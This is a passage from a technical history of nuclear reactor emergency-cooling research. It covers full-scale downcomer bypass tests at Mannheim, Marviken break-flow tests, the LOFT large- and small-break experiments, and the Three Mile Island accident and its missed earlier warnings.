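The operators injected about 500 kilograms of cold water per second into each of the three intact cold legs. Loop 1 joined the vessel next to the broken leg, and Loops 2 and 3 joined it on the far side. At steam flows between 100 and 320 kilograms per second, all the water from Loop 1 went out of the break, while nearly all the water from Loops 2 and 3 reached the bottom of the vessel. Above 320, some of the water from Loops 2 and 3 also went out of the break. Below 100, some of the water from Loop 1 also reached the bottom. Thermometers around the downcomer confirmed this pattern, showing broad streams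 of cold water falling on the side away from the break and steam rising towards it.

Tests in the small vessels had not shown this. Rothe had reported that geometric details, including the arrangement of the cold legs, had no significant effect on the data, although he had listed possible "channelling" of steam and water at large scale among the uncertainties. At full size, the position of the cold leg had the largest effect.

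In the worked example, with 320 kilograms of steam per second at 4 bar, the Creare formula predicts that no water flows down if condensation is ignored. But the water at Mannheim was 115 °C below boiling and condensed some of the steam. Creare allowed for this by subtracting a fifth of the steam that the cold water could condense in theory, here about 70 kilograms per second. The formula then predicts that roughly 100 kilograms of water per second flow down, while the two far loops at Mannheim delivered nearly 1,000.

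Researchers still disagree about what the result means for scaling. Damerell and Simons concluded that the Wallis form may predict delivery at full size better than the Kutateladze form, which an earlier NRC evaluation had recommended. Glaeser and Rohatgi concluded that neither form applies at full size, because steam and water take separate paths in a large downcomer and have little contact. Glaeser and Rohatgi's view fits the physics better. An average over the whole downcomer can be close to the Wallis value, but it combines one loop that delivers no water with two that deliver nearly all of theirs, and it would change if the loops were positioned differently.

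Glaeser therefore added the position of the cold leg to the Kutateladze relation, through a length L:

L = ½πd sin²(θ/2)

Here d is the outer diameter of the downcomer and θ is the angle between the cold leg and the broken one. The steam flow that stops all the water from a leg is proportional to L. At 4 bar, the relation gives about 100 kilograms per second for a leg 45 degrees from the break and about 600 for one at 135 degrees. The lower figure matches the flow at which water from Loop 1 began to get down, but Glaeser fitted the constants to the UPTF data, so the match is not an independent check. Bestion and colleagues conclude from the bypass experiments that flow regimes can change at larger sizes in ways that no extrapolation predicts.

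### Consequences for the calculated accident

In a test at Mannheim in which the pressure fell as in a real blowdown, steam at first swept out nearly all the injected water. At about 8 bar, water abruptly began to reach the lower plenum. In comparable tests at the Cylindrical Core Test Facility, this happened at only 2 to 3 bar, almost at the end of blowdown. By the time the pressure at Mannheim had levelled off, the lower plenum was full nearly to the bottom of the core barrel. Refill thus overlaps with blowdown, and Damerell and Simons estimate that this shortens the time before reflood by about 10 seconds and lowers the cladding temperature at the start of reflood by about 100 °C. The Appendix K rule, which counts all water injected during the bypass period as lost, is pessimistic by about these amounts.

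TRAC reproduced the one-sided flow only after changes to the code and its nodalisation. An older version, TRAC-PF1/MOD1, strongly underpredicted the delivery. A newer version predicted it adequately when the user divided the downcomer into eight sectors around the ring, but not with four. An NRC evaluation found that the older version's error raised the calculated peak cladding temperature by at most 19 °C, so a large error in the delivery had little effect on the figure that regulators judge.

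UPTF also checked the flooding relation in a hot leg, where flooding matters in small-break accidents. Steam from the core flows along the top of the pipe to the steam generator, condenses in the generator, and runs back as water along the bottom of the pipe. In the full-size pipe, 75 centimetres across, the Wallis relation held with C = 0.69, close to the values from small pipes. Gravity acts across a horizontal pipe, so the pipe's height limits the waves at every scale. The steam flow expected at 2 per cent of full power was far below the flooding limit.

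The Mannheim results also have limits as a guide to real plants. The test vessel's cold legs were 45 and 135 degrees apart, as in a Westinghouse plant. Combustion Engineering's reference plant has them 60 and 120 degrees apart, which may let more water down from the leg nearest the break. Some plants also have a cylindrical steel shield in the downcomer that raises the steam speed by about 30 per cent, but UPTF had none. On the other hand, Westinghouse plants of 3,400 megawatts inject about 700 kilograms per second from each accumulator towards the end of its discharge, so they would condense more steam than the test did.

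### Break flow at Marviken

Another group of experiments measured how fast water escapes through a break. This critical flow is hard to predict because it depends on how long the water has to boil. As hot water approaches the hole, its pressure drops and it starts to boil, but bubbles need time to grow. At 50 metres per second, water passes through a laboratory nozzle three centimetres long in less than a thousandth of a second and comes out mostly as liquid. Liquid is much denser than steam, so more mass gets through than if boiling kept up with the pressure drop. In a nozzle 1.5 metres long, the water has fifty times as long to boil at the same speed, so a formula fitted to small nozzles may overstate the flow.

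Sweden abandoned a reactor at Marviken in 1970 before it ran, which left a full-size vessel free for such tests. According to the OECD NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*, an international project ran 27 critical-flow tests there between mid-1977 and December 1979. The vessel was 24.5 metres high and 5.2 metres across. Water and steam left it through a pipe 72 centimetres wide, about as wide as a cold leg, and then through one of nine nozzles. The largest nozzle was about half a metre across, and the nozzles' lengths ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 times their diameters. Instruments recorded the flow and the pressure and temperature at the nozzle inlet, enough for a modeller to test a critical-flow formula without simulating a plant.

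Rosdahl and Caraher (1986), in *Assessment of RELAP5/MOD 2 Against Critical Flow Data From Marviken Tests*, simulated tests with nozzles 30 and 50 centimetres wide. RELAP5 overpredicted the flow by 10 to 25 per cent unless they applied discharge coefficients, multipliers that in effect make the hole smaller. Tesinsky (2019), in *Validation of the Moody and Henry-Fauske Critical Flow Models in APROS*, used a coefficient of 0.75 with two standard formulas. Both formulas then came close to the data for steam-water mixtures but underpredicted the flow of water below its boiling point. A single multiplier therefore cannot fit both states, and in an accident the fluid at the break changes from one to the other within seconds.

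A comparison published by the NRC found that the Ransom–Trapp formula matched the Marviken data better in TRACE than in RELAP5. The accuracy of a closure relation thus depends partly on the code that uses it, and validating it in one code does not validate it in another. The accuracy of the calculations did not depend on the nozzle's length-to-diameter ratio.

### Reflood in bundles of heated rods

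For reflood, the quantity that a code needs is the heat transfer coefficient h, the heat that passes from each square metre of cladding to the fluid for every degree of temperature difference. Nobody can measure it directly. Experimenters put thermocouples inside electrically heated rods and work it out from how fast the rods heat up or cool down. For one metre of rod, ignoring heat that flows along its length:

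C dT/dt = q − πDh(T − T_sat)

C is the heat capacity of that metre, q is the electrical power supplied to it, D is the rod's diameter, T is its temperature and T_sat is the boiling point. Only h is unknown. Repeating the calculation at many heights and flooding speeds gives a set of values for h, to which developers fit formulas that depend on local conditions and the distance above the quench front.

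In the United States, Westinghouse ran the FLECHT-SEASET tests around 1980 with a bundle of 161 full-length rods. Droplets carried up by the steam cooled the rods well above the quench front, even when water entered at less than an inch per second, the range in which Appendix K allows credit only for steam cooling. At Karlsruhe, the FEBA tests used sleeves on some rods of a 25-rod bundle to simulate swollen cladding. A moderate narrowing could improve cooling just above it by breaking up the droplets, while a severe one left the rods downstream hotter. The PERICLES tests at Grenoble placed three fuel assemblies side by side and gave the middle one more power. Steam and water moved sideways between them, which a single bundle in a narrow housing cannot show. Analysts later used FEBA and PERICLES data to test their uncertainty estimates.

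Bestion and colleagues note that electrical rods store substantially less heat than fuel rods, though they consider this difference manageable as long as the rods keep their shape.

Reflood tests at the Japanese facilities of the 2D/3D programme used larger cores and showed the same cooling above the quench front. Water spread almost evenly across the core. When engineers injected the water above the core instead, it fell in limited regions below the injection points, and the rods there cooled sooner.

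### Conditions that the experimenter sets

In all these tests, the experimenters set the steam flow, the flooding speed or the state of the water at the nozzle, which in a plant depend on the rest of the circuit. This can create behaviour that a plant would not have. In many of the small-vessel tests, water reached the lower plenum in repeated slugs. Rothe attributes this mainly to the steam supply, which was choked and so delivered the same flow whatever happened in the vessel, causing steam pressure to build up beneath the held-up water. An especially stiff supply made the slugs much worse, and a very compliant one, closer to that in a reactor, eliminated them. The flooding curve was the same in both cases, so Rothe concluded that analysts of real plants need not model the slugs.

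A reflood test on a rod bundle covers the steam and droplets only until they leave the rods. In a plant they go on into the upper plenum, the hot legs and the inlets of the steam generators, where much of the water drops out before it can evaporate in the tubes. Damerell and Simons estimate that this delays steam binding by 20 to 30 seconds and lowers the peak cladding temperature during reflood by about 180 °C. However, boiling on the hot walls of the downcomer, together with water that steam carries out of the break, can lower the water level that drives the reflood by up to a metre, which they estimate raises the peak by 15 °C.

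The difficulty is clearest in the downcomer. In some tests, Creare's engineers let the steam flow respond to the water instead of fixing it. The cold water condensed steam, which lowered the pressure and drew more steam up the downcomer, and the added flow was enough to throw the water out of the break. Rothe found that such a system tends to settle at the steam flow just sufficient to keep bypass going, possibly for a long time. Creare's formula gave the amount of water that would fall against a given steam flow, but the steam flow had to come from a system code. RELAP4, the code then in use, treated steam and water in a cell as always reaching the same temperature, and it significantly overstated how much steam the cold water would remove.

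## 1976 to 1985: the LOFT reactor and large-break tests of a whole system

Engineers needed a whole circuit with a nuclear core to see how the steam flow and the flooding speed determined each other while the fuel heated up. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho was the only integral facility with such a core, and it ran its first large-break test with nuclear heating on 9 December 1978.

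### A working reactor at one forty-fifth scale

LOFT was a complete pressurised water reactor with a thermal power of 50 megawatts. Its circuit had a volume of 7.63 cubic metres, about 1/45 of the 346.6 cubic metres in Trojan, a four-loop American plant (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989, *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*).

One working loop, with a steam generator and two parallel pumps, represented three of the plant's four loops. The fourth, where the break occurred, had a dummy pump and steam generator that resisted the flow as real ones would. Two fast valves connected this loop's hot and cold legs to a large tank, which simulated the back-pressure of a containment building. When the operators opened both valves, water rushed out as if from the two ends of a severed pipe.

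The core contained 1,300 rods of the same make-up as commercial fuel, but they were only 1.68 metres long, less than half the length of a power plant's. A 3,540-megawatt plant scaled to 1/45 of its volume would produce about 78 megawatts, but the large-break tests ran at 25 to 49. The engineers matched conditions at the hottest rods rather than total power. In test L2-3, the hottest rod gave off 39.4 kilowatts per metre and the water warmed by 32 °C on its way through the core, as in the four-loop Zion plant near Chicago. But the hottest point in LOFT had 2.34 times the average power, compared with 1.6 times at Zion. Per litre of water in the circuit, the core therefore produced only about half as much heat as Zion's, and the pumps moved about half as much water.

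To work up to a full accident, the engineers first ran six large-break tests without nuclear heat, the last with the real core in place but shut down. They then raised the power from test to test.

### The early rewet

Code calculations and tests in the Semiscale rig had led the engineers to expect the cladding, once dry, to stay hot until emergency water reached the core.

Test L2-2, at 24.9 megawatts, at first went as expected. The hottest cladding dried out after one second and reached 516 °C at about six seconds. Then water rewetted the rods throughout the core, and by eight seconds the cladding had cooled to the water's boiling point, ten seconds before the accumulators began to inject. In L2-3, on 12 May 1979, the power was 36.7 megawatts and the cladding peaked at 641 °C, but the same early rewet followed.

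The water came from the reactor's own pumps, which the operators left running until 200 seconds after the break. The mass of water M in the vessel changes according to

dM/dt = W_in − W_out

where W_in is the flow arriving through the intact cold leg and W_out is the flow leaving through the broken loop. At first W_out was much larger, because water below its boiling point leaves a break as dense liquid. After three to four seconds, hotter water from the core reached the break and began to boil there, and the outflow dropped abruptly. The water in the intact cold leg stayed below its boiling point for about two seconds longer, so the pumps could still push it into the vessel at nearly the original rate. Five seconds after the break, the inflow exceeded the outflow in the broken cold leg by about 60 kilograms per second. The surplus ran down the downcomer and up through the core.

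Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, describe how engineers tried to find out why the RELAP4 code had missed the rewet. Putting the measured starting conditions into the code made no difference. A different formula for heat transfer through a steam film gave a better peak temperature but still no rewet. The stored heat in the rods seemed correct because it agreed with how fast they had warmed up.

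However, RELAP4 had overpredicted the flow out of the broken cold leg by as much as 120 kilograms per second, and so calculated that the flow at the top of the core almost stopped. The engineers multiplied the code's two critical-flow formulas, one for water below its boiling point and one for boiling mixtures, by 0.848. They also lowered the steam content at which the code switched between them from 2 per cent by mass to 0.25 per cent. The code calculated a rewet only with all these changes together.

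They then used the adjusted model to predict L2-3. It calculated the flows well but again failed to predict the rewet. Modro and colleagues report a second fault in the formula for the critical heat flux, the rate of heating above which steam separates the metal from the water. The formula was unsuitable for the low flows in the LOFT core. Another formula brought the results closer to the data, but the calculated peak temperature was still about 70 °C too high. They attribute the remaining error to the code's treatment of the fuel pellets, which crack in service and move closer to the cladding, and so store less heat than the code assumed.

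The support from Semiscale had also been weaker than it looked. In a Semiscale test meant to match LOFT, the experimenters set the heater power to reproduce the cladding temperatures that a code had predicted for LOFT. Those predictions included no rewet, so the rods received too much heat and the test could not show that the code was wrong about rewet.

### Tests with the pumps cut off

When a plant loses its outside electricity supply, its pumps lose power, although heavy flywheels keep them turning for a while. The engineers wanted to know how hot the fuel would become without the early rewet, but after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 the programme turned mainly to small breaks. The next large-break test, L2-5, was run in June 1982.

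At 0.94 seconds after the break, the operators switched off the pumps, which they had disconnected from their flywheels. The flow in the intact loop collapsed about a second and a half before water at the break began to boil. Only about 9 kilograms of surplus water entered the vessel, too little to wet the core, and the cladding temperature peaked at 804 °C about half a minute after the break. The RELAP5 code had predicted a peak of 809 °C, but much too early, and it had missed the water that fell from the upper plenum after about 15 seconds and cooled the top of the core. The agreement to within 5 °C is therefore weak evidence that the code described the accident well. Many groups' calculations of L2-5, published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), likewise predicted the heating of the cladding better than when it became wet again.

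By then the NRC was handing over LOFT to an OECD project funded by ten countries. The NRC's planned test L2-6 became the project's LP-02-6, which the operators ran in October 1983 at 46 megawatts. They switched off the pumps at the start but left the flywheels connected for 16.5 seconds, much as in a real plant. About 135 kilograms of surplus water entered the vessel and wetted the lower two-thirds of the core. For the earlier tests with running pumps, Modro and colleagues give a surplus of 700 kilograms in two seconds. This cannot be right, because the intact loop carried only about 200 kilograms per second.

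LP-LB-1, early in 1984, was the most severe of these tests and represented British licensing limits. The power was 49.3 megawatts, and the operators disconnected the pumps from their flywheels 0.63 seconds after the break. The accumulators supplied 70 per cent as much water as in LP-02-6, and the injection pumps half as much. The cladding reached 988 °C during blowdown, cooled a little as water fell from above, and climbed again to 984 °C before the emergency water quenched the whole core at 72 seconds. The version of TRAC used for the prediction contained an error in its formula for heat flow between pellet and cladding. After the test, a corrected version using the measured starting conditions calculated a peak about 60 °C below the measured one.

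| Test | Power | Hottest rod | Main pumps | Calculated peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 24.9 MW | 26.4 kW/m | running | too high, no rewet | 516 °C |
| L2-3 | 36.7 MW | 39.4 kW/m | running | about 710 °C (after the test) | 641 °C |
| L2-5 | 36.0 MW | 40.1 kW/m | off, no flywheels | 809 °C (before the test) | 804 °C |
| LP-LB-1 | 49.3 MW | 51.7 kW/m | off, no flywheels | about 930 °C (after the test) | 988 °C |

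Wahba and Pointner, in *Thermal Hydraulics of LOFT Large Break Experiments and its Simulations with DRUFAN-02*, judged most of the measurements reproducible. In LP-FP-1, in December 1984, the operators wanted the fuel to overheat until some rods burst, so they again disconnected the pumps from the flywheels. The lower half of the core rewetted anyway, partly because the pumps had been running faster before the break than in LP-LB-1, moving 487 kilograms of water per second through the loop instead of 306. Nitrogen had also remained in an injection pipe since a failed attempt a week earlier. As the pressure fell, the gas expanded and pushed about 200 kilograms of water onto the top of the core. The water quenched most of the core and delayed the main heat-up until about 80 seconds into the test.

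In July 1985 the operators deliberately damaged the fuel in LP-FP-2, the last of the project's 44 experiments in nine years.

### The thermocouple dispute

The evidence for the early rewet came mainly from 186 thermocouples welded to the outside of 76 fuel rods. Some engineers doubted this evidence because a thermocouple on the surface of a rod acts as a small fin and may cool the metal beneath it. The water might also have wetted only the thermocouples, or small patches around them, while the rest of the cladding stayed hot.

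Early tests at Idaho seemed to support the doubters. The experimenters heated two electrical rods, one with thermocouples on the outside and one without, and sent water past them at 70 bar. The rod with external thermocouples quenched in about half the time. But these heater rods were solid inside, and heat flowed out of them almost as fast as the water removed it from the surface. In a nuclear rod, the uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and a narrow gap separates it from the cladding. Water can therefore wet the cladding after removing little more heat than the thin metal holds.

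The experimenters repeated the test with a German heater rod called REBEKA, which had ceramic pellets and a gap. In a bundle of nine rods, it cooled from about 630 °C and quenched in less than three seconds. External thermocouples made almost no difference. A solid rod in the same position cooled gradually for ten seconds and did not quench until it reached about 430 °C.

Twelve experiments in the Power Burst Facility, a research reactor in Idaho, used real nuclear fuel. In each, all four rods had internal thermocouples and two also had external ones. Both kinds of rod quenched, but those with external thermocouples had peak temperatures 101 to 115 °C lower. Part of the difference arose because the external thermocouples made the rods dry out later. The analysis attributed the rest, between 42 and 65 per cent of the difference, to the thermocouples acting as cooling fins. Modro and colleagues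 accept the delay but hold that fin cooling did not make the measurements less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The figures are rough because the flow around the four rods was not exactly the same.

LP-02-6 supplied the best evidence, because some of its rods had thermocouples in the centre of the fuel pellets. Wetting a thermocouple on the surface cannot cool the centre of a pellet unless the cladding cools as well. After the rewet at about eight seconds, the centre temperatures fell in the same way in three rods, two of which had no external thermocouples. In LP-LB-1, which had no early rewet, the centre temperatures of the hottest rods did not fall this way.

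The effect the doubters had described did occur in LP-FP-1, where water wet some thermocouples while the fuel around them stayed hot. When those thermocouples dried out, their readings rose much faster than those of neighbouring ones. Modro and colleagues found no such jumps after the early rewets in L2-2, L2-3 and LP-02-6.

The rewet was therefore real, but the measured peaks were probably too low. The thermocouples also affected how the rods cooled late in the accident, when water moved more slowly. In LP-LB-1, rods with external thermocouples quenched up to 20 seconds earlier than rods without them, and the NEPTUN reflood tests in Switzerland showed a similar effect. As of 1989, nobody had settled how much to correct the LOFT data.

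### Measured temperatures and the licensing method

The highest temperature in these tests, 988 °C, was 216 °C below the licensing limit of 1,204 °C. Adding the largest thermocouple error found in the Power Burst Facility gives about 1,100 °C, still about 100 °C below the limit. But the limit applies to a calculation for a plant, so this gap is not the safety margin of any particular power station. The tests are more informative about the individual assumptions in Appendix K.

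Whenever the pumps kept running, the LOFT rods returned to efficient boiling during blowdown, which Appendix K does not let an analyst count. In L2-3, more than 60 per cent of the heat stored in the core left the fuel within the first ten seconds. The Appendix K calculation keeps this heat in the rods, and Leach and Linebarger concluded that the method was considerably more pessimistic than anyone had thought. In L2-5 and LP-LB-1, however, a rapid loss of pump flow removed this benefit, so a regulator who credits the return to boiling also has to be sure how the pumps will behave.

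Modro and colleagues concluded that LOFT lost only a small part of the injected water to bypass and that the effect "is not of concern". They based this partly on the failed first attempt at LP-FP-1, when the emergency system injected directly into the downcomer and lower plenum. The lower plenum filled at about the same time as in tests with injection into the cold leg. Their conclusion is too broad for a plant, because LOFT had a single intact cold leg and could not show the difference between near and far legs that appeared at Mannheim.

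During reflood, the water in LOFT rose at 10 to 15 centimetres per second, far above 2.5 centimetres per second, the rate below which Appendix K allows credit only for steam cooling. The reactor's small size probably helped, because a short core with low power relative to the volume of the circuit produces less steam to hold the water back.

### From LOFT to a power plant

Leach and Linebarger made the strongest claim for the scaling. They used the RELAP4 settings that had reproduced the rewet in L2-2 to calculate the same accident at Zion. The results resembled the LOFT measurements, though the cladding temperatures were somewhat lower than those the same model calculated for LOFT. They concluded that LOFT was correctly scaled and that large plants would probably rewet too.

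The argument is partly circular because it assumes that the code extrapolates correctly from LOFT to Zion, which the scaling comparison was supposed to establish. The engineers had also adjusted the code to fit L2-2, and it had failed on the next test with the same settings.

The water balance gives a better reason to expect a rewet at Zion, because it does not depend on those settings. A large plant pumps about twice as much water as LOFT relative to the volume of its circuit, and the unwanted rewet in LP-FP-1 showed that a higher initial flow makes rewetting more likely. The result also depends on the number of cold legs. When one breaks, three pumps keep supplying the vessel in a plant with four cold legs, two in a plant with three, and one in a plant with two. Modro and colleagues considered an early rewet highly likely with four cold legs. With three, they thought it would depend on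 when the pumps stopped and how quickly they slowed down, and with two they thought it would probably never happen.

LOFT could reveal a process that the codes had missed, and show that emergency cooling worked in a real, if small, reactor. The peak temperature in a full-size plant still had to be calculated with a code, because reflood there involved a core more than twice as tall and working steam generators in every loop. Modro and colleagues judged in 1989 that the codes calculated the flows in LOFT relatively well, but not the cooling and rewetting of the fuel.

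## 1979: Three Mile Island and the neglected small break

### Why the largest break came first

Most of the experiments and research money of the 1970s went to one accident, the complete break of a cold leg. It makes the heaviest demand on emergency cooling because the vessel empties in less than half a minute. Engineers reasoned that equipment able to replace the water that fast could easily cope with a smaller hole. Section 50.46 required applicants to calculate breaks of several sizes, but the large ones usually gave the highest cladding temperatures and so set a plant's operating limits.

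The reasoning is sound for the amount of water the system has to supply, but not for the pressure at which it has to inject. After a small break the pressure can stay above 40 bar for many minutes, and until it falls only the high-pressure pumps can inject. Of the 25 Westinghouse plants covered in an NRC staff paper that Stello (1982) circulated to a review committee in *CRGR Meeting Number 20*, 13 had pumps that could inject at full working pressure, while nine had pumps that could not inject until the pressure fell below about 107 bar.

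The staff also conceded in their paper that Appendix K gave less margin for small breaks than for large ones. Its only significant pessimistic assumptions for a small break were high decay heat, an uneven distribution of power in the core and the failure of one piece of equipment. Applicants did not have to consider operators switching off working equipment. Operators would hardly have time to do that in a large break, but a small break can last for hours.

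### The Reactor Safety Study

Analysts already had reasons to look at smaller breaks. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated how often each kind of accident would happen, instead of asking whether a plant could survive a chosen worst case. It found two main routes to a melted core. One was a LOCA in which emergency cooling failed. The other was a transient (an upset, such as a loss of water to the steam generators, that forces the reactor to shut down) followed by a failure to remove the decay heat.

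The frequency of core melting is a sum over all the starting events:

F = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Here f is how often an event happens and p is the chance that the safety systems then fail. The study estimated that breaks equivalent to a hole more than six inches (15 centimetres) across would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and breaks of half an inch to two inches about once in 1,000. If emergency cooling were equally reliable for both, small breaks would cause ten times as many core melts. For the pressurised water reactor it analysed, small breaks and transients together contributed much more to the total than large breaks did.

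The study's estimate for all causes was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to confirm or refute it. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for understating its uncertainties, but also complained that research and regulation gave too little weight to transients, small breaks and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before a transient at Three Mile Island led to a small break.

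### The accident by the clock

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with a thermal power of 2,772 megawatts. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, it was running at 97 per cent power when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and the pressure in the reactor circuit rose. Within a few seconds the relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction.

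At 13 seconds the pressure was low enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open ended, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because someone had left two valves in the line closed. The operators did not discover this for eight minutes.

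After two minutes the pressure had fallen to about 110 bar and two high-pressure pumps began to inject, together supplying about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had been trained not to fill the pressuriser completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. At about four and a half minutes they stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later the water in the hot legs began to boil.

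For more than an hour the four main pumps kept the fuel cool by pushing a mixture of water and steam through the core. As the share of steam grew, the pumps began to shake. The operators stopped two of them at 73 minutes and the other two at 100 minutes, expecting the water to keep circulating naturally. Instead, the steam separated from the water and blocked the flow by collecting at the top of the hot legs, which in this design rise in a tall bend before they enter the steam generators. By then about 120 cubic metres of water, more than a third of the water in the circuit, had escaped through the relief valve and the drain line.

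The core's decay heat was small compared with what the injection pumps could have removed. For a core that had run at full power for three months, the Way–Wigner formula gives about 22 megawatts of decay heat at 100 minutes, enough to boil away about 8 kilograms of cold injected water per second at 70 bar. The two injection pumps together could deliver about 60 kilograms per second, while the throttled flow would have supplied about 6 if it had continued at 100 gallons a minute.

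Between ten and twenty minutes after the last pump stopped, the water level fell below the top of the core. The operators did not close a second valve behind the faulty one until two hours and 22 minutes into the accident, and much of the core later melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in its early stages.

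### Why the level instrument misled

In normal operation the pressuriser is the only part of the circuit that contains steam, so its water level shows how much water the whole circuit holds. The mass of water M is, ignoring the small mass of the steam,

M = ρ_w (V − V_p − V_c)

where ρ_w is the density of the water, V is the volume of the circuit, V_p is the volume of steam in the pressuriser and V_c is the volume of steam everywhere else. The level instrument measures only V_p. A rising level, or a shrinking V_p, therefore means more water only as long as V_c stays at zero.

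Once water boils in the core and the hot legs, the growing volume of steam pushes water along the connecting pipe into the pressuriser. If the steam space in the pressuriser shrinks from 20 to 5 cubic metres while 60 cubic metres of steam form elsewhere in the circuit, the pressuriser level instrument shows a gain of 15 cubic metres of water, although the circuit has lost 45.

The position of the hole made this worse, because steam escaping from the top of the pressuriser kept the pressure there slightly lower than in the rest of the circuit, so water moved towards it. The connecting pipe also dips before it reaches the hot leg, and in a Babcock & Wilcox plant this dip can trap water in the pressuriser after the hot leg has emptied. A pressure difference of 0.7 bar can hold up a ten-metre column of hot water.

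The control room displayed both temperature and pressure, which together would have revealed the steam. Water at 306 °C starts to boil when the pressure falls to about 93 bar. But nobody had trained the operators to compare the two readings during an accident, and no instrument on the panel compared them automatically.

### Davis-Besse and the memoranda

The same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the high-pressure injection, apparently because they relied on the level. According to the President's Commission, nothing serious followed because the plant was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated.

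In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed giving utilities clearer rules on when they could stop the injection. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the proposal in February 1978. He warned that at full power the same event could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Colleagues in another department worried that the new rules would lead operators to fill the circuit completely, and asked for a review. They got no answer before the accident, and the company did not send the rules to its customers. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

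Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was buying Babcock & Wilcox reactors, reached a similar conclusion by analysing very small breaks. He saw that the pressuriser could stay full while the rest of the circuit lost water, and that operators who trusted its level might stop the injection too soon. Both the manufacturer and the NRC had his analysis before the accident. An NRC official warned of misleading levels in January 1978, but the agency did not pass the warning on to the plants either.

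Some investigators blamed operator error. The Kemeny commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a severe accident, but did not consider this the fundamental cause, given their poor instructions and confusing signals. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded in January 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not in hardware. The earlier warnings support both conclusions, since the relevant knowledge was available without a new experiment or a better code. Steam tables give the boiling point of water at any pressure, Davis-Besse had shown how the level would behave, and Dunn had described the correct response.

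Specialists were much less sure what a circuit full of steam and water does when the main pumps keep running, and when they stop.

### The NRC reverses its advice on the pumps

The core at Three Mile Island had stayed cool while the reactor coolant pumps were running and overheated after they stopped. In April 1979 the NRC therefore told operators to leave some of these pumps on after a drop in pressure started emergency injection. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had to keep at least one pump running in each loop. Westinghouse plants with two loops had to keep one pump running, and those with three or four loops had to keep two running.

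In early July Babcock & Wilcox told the NRC staff that its calculations contradicted the advice to keep the pumps running. For certain small breaks, running pumps made the circuit lose more water. The fuel stayed cool while the pumps ran, but if they stopped after much of the water had gone, the circulating mixture collapsed and the core came out of the water. Stopping them within about three minutes of the break avoided this. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering found the same danger in their own designs. On 26 July, less than four months after its first advice, the NRC instructed operators to stop all the main pumps as soon as the reactor had shut down and low pressure had started the injection.

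This happens because the pumps affect what escapes through the break. When they stop early, gravity separates the steam from the water, the water level in the pipes drops below the break, and mostly steam escapes. Running pumps keep the two mixed, so water, which is about twenty times as dense as steam at 70 bar, keeps reaching a break in the cold leg.

Every step of this argument came from codes that engineers had checked mainly against large breaks, so the NRC needed experiments.

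### The LOFT small-break tests

LOFT began testing small breaks two months after the accident. In test L3-0, on 31 May 1979, the operators opened the relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, creating the same kind of leak as at Three Mile Island, with the core in place but shut down. *Quick-look report on LOFT nonnuclear experiment L3-0* describes it as the first of the small and intermediate break series. The engineers who analysed it concluded that the codes needed more work before they could predict small breaks as accurately as large ones.

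Tests at full power followed. In L3-1, in November 1979, more water left through the break than the injection pumps could replace. In L3-2, in February 1980, the break represented a broken pipe one inch (2.5 centimetres) across. The pressure fell until the injection roughly matched the outflow, then levelled off, according to *Quick-look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L3-2*. The operators had to lower it further, as planned, to finish cooling the reactor.

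Two tests compared running and stopped coolant pumps. Both started at about 50 megawatts and had a hole in the cold leg that represented a four-inch (10-centimetre) pipe break in a large plant, 2.5 per cent of the cold-leg area. In L3-5, on 29 September 1980, the operators stopped the pumps within a second of the break. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L3-5/L3-5A* (Adams, 1980) describes how natural circulation carried heat to the steam generator, and the pressures on its two sides fell together for twelve minutes. Then the water level dropped below the hole, and steam began to escape. Because a kilogram of steam carries more than twice as much energy as a kilogram of boiling water, the reactor could lose its heat through the break, and its pressure fell faster. After 24 minutes the injection pumps were supplying more water than was leaving. The circuit then held 3,350 kilograms,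 61 per cent of what it started with.

In L3-6, on 10 December 1980, the operators left the pumps running. Kmetyk (1983), in *RELAP5 Assessment*, reports that after 39 minutes steam filled about 90 per cent of the circuit's volume on average, yet the flow still cooled the cladding. The operators then switched the pumps off to see what would happen. The cladding began to heat up 25 seconds later and reached 364 °C within another 70 seconds. A very large flow of emergency water then quenched it.

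| | L3-5 | L3-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main pumps | stopped within 1 second of the break | stopped after 2,371 seconds |
| Least water in the circuit | 3,350 kg, after 1,480 seconds | 650 kg, after 2,460 seconds |
| Core | covered by at least 0.6 metres of water | cooled until the pumps stopped, then partly uncovered |

With the pumps running, the circuit ended up with about a fifth as much water as with them stopped. The tests confirmed the mechanism the manufacturers had calculated. The peak temperature of 364 °C was harmless, but it is a poor guide to plant behavior because LOFT had full-size emergency pumps and accumulators ready to flood its short core.

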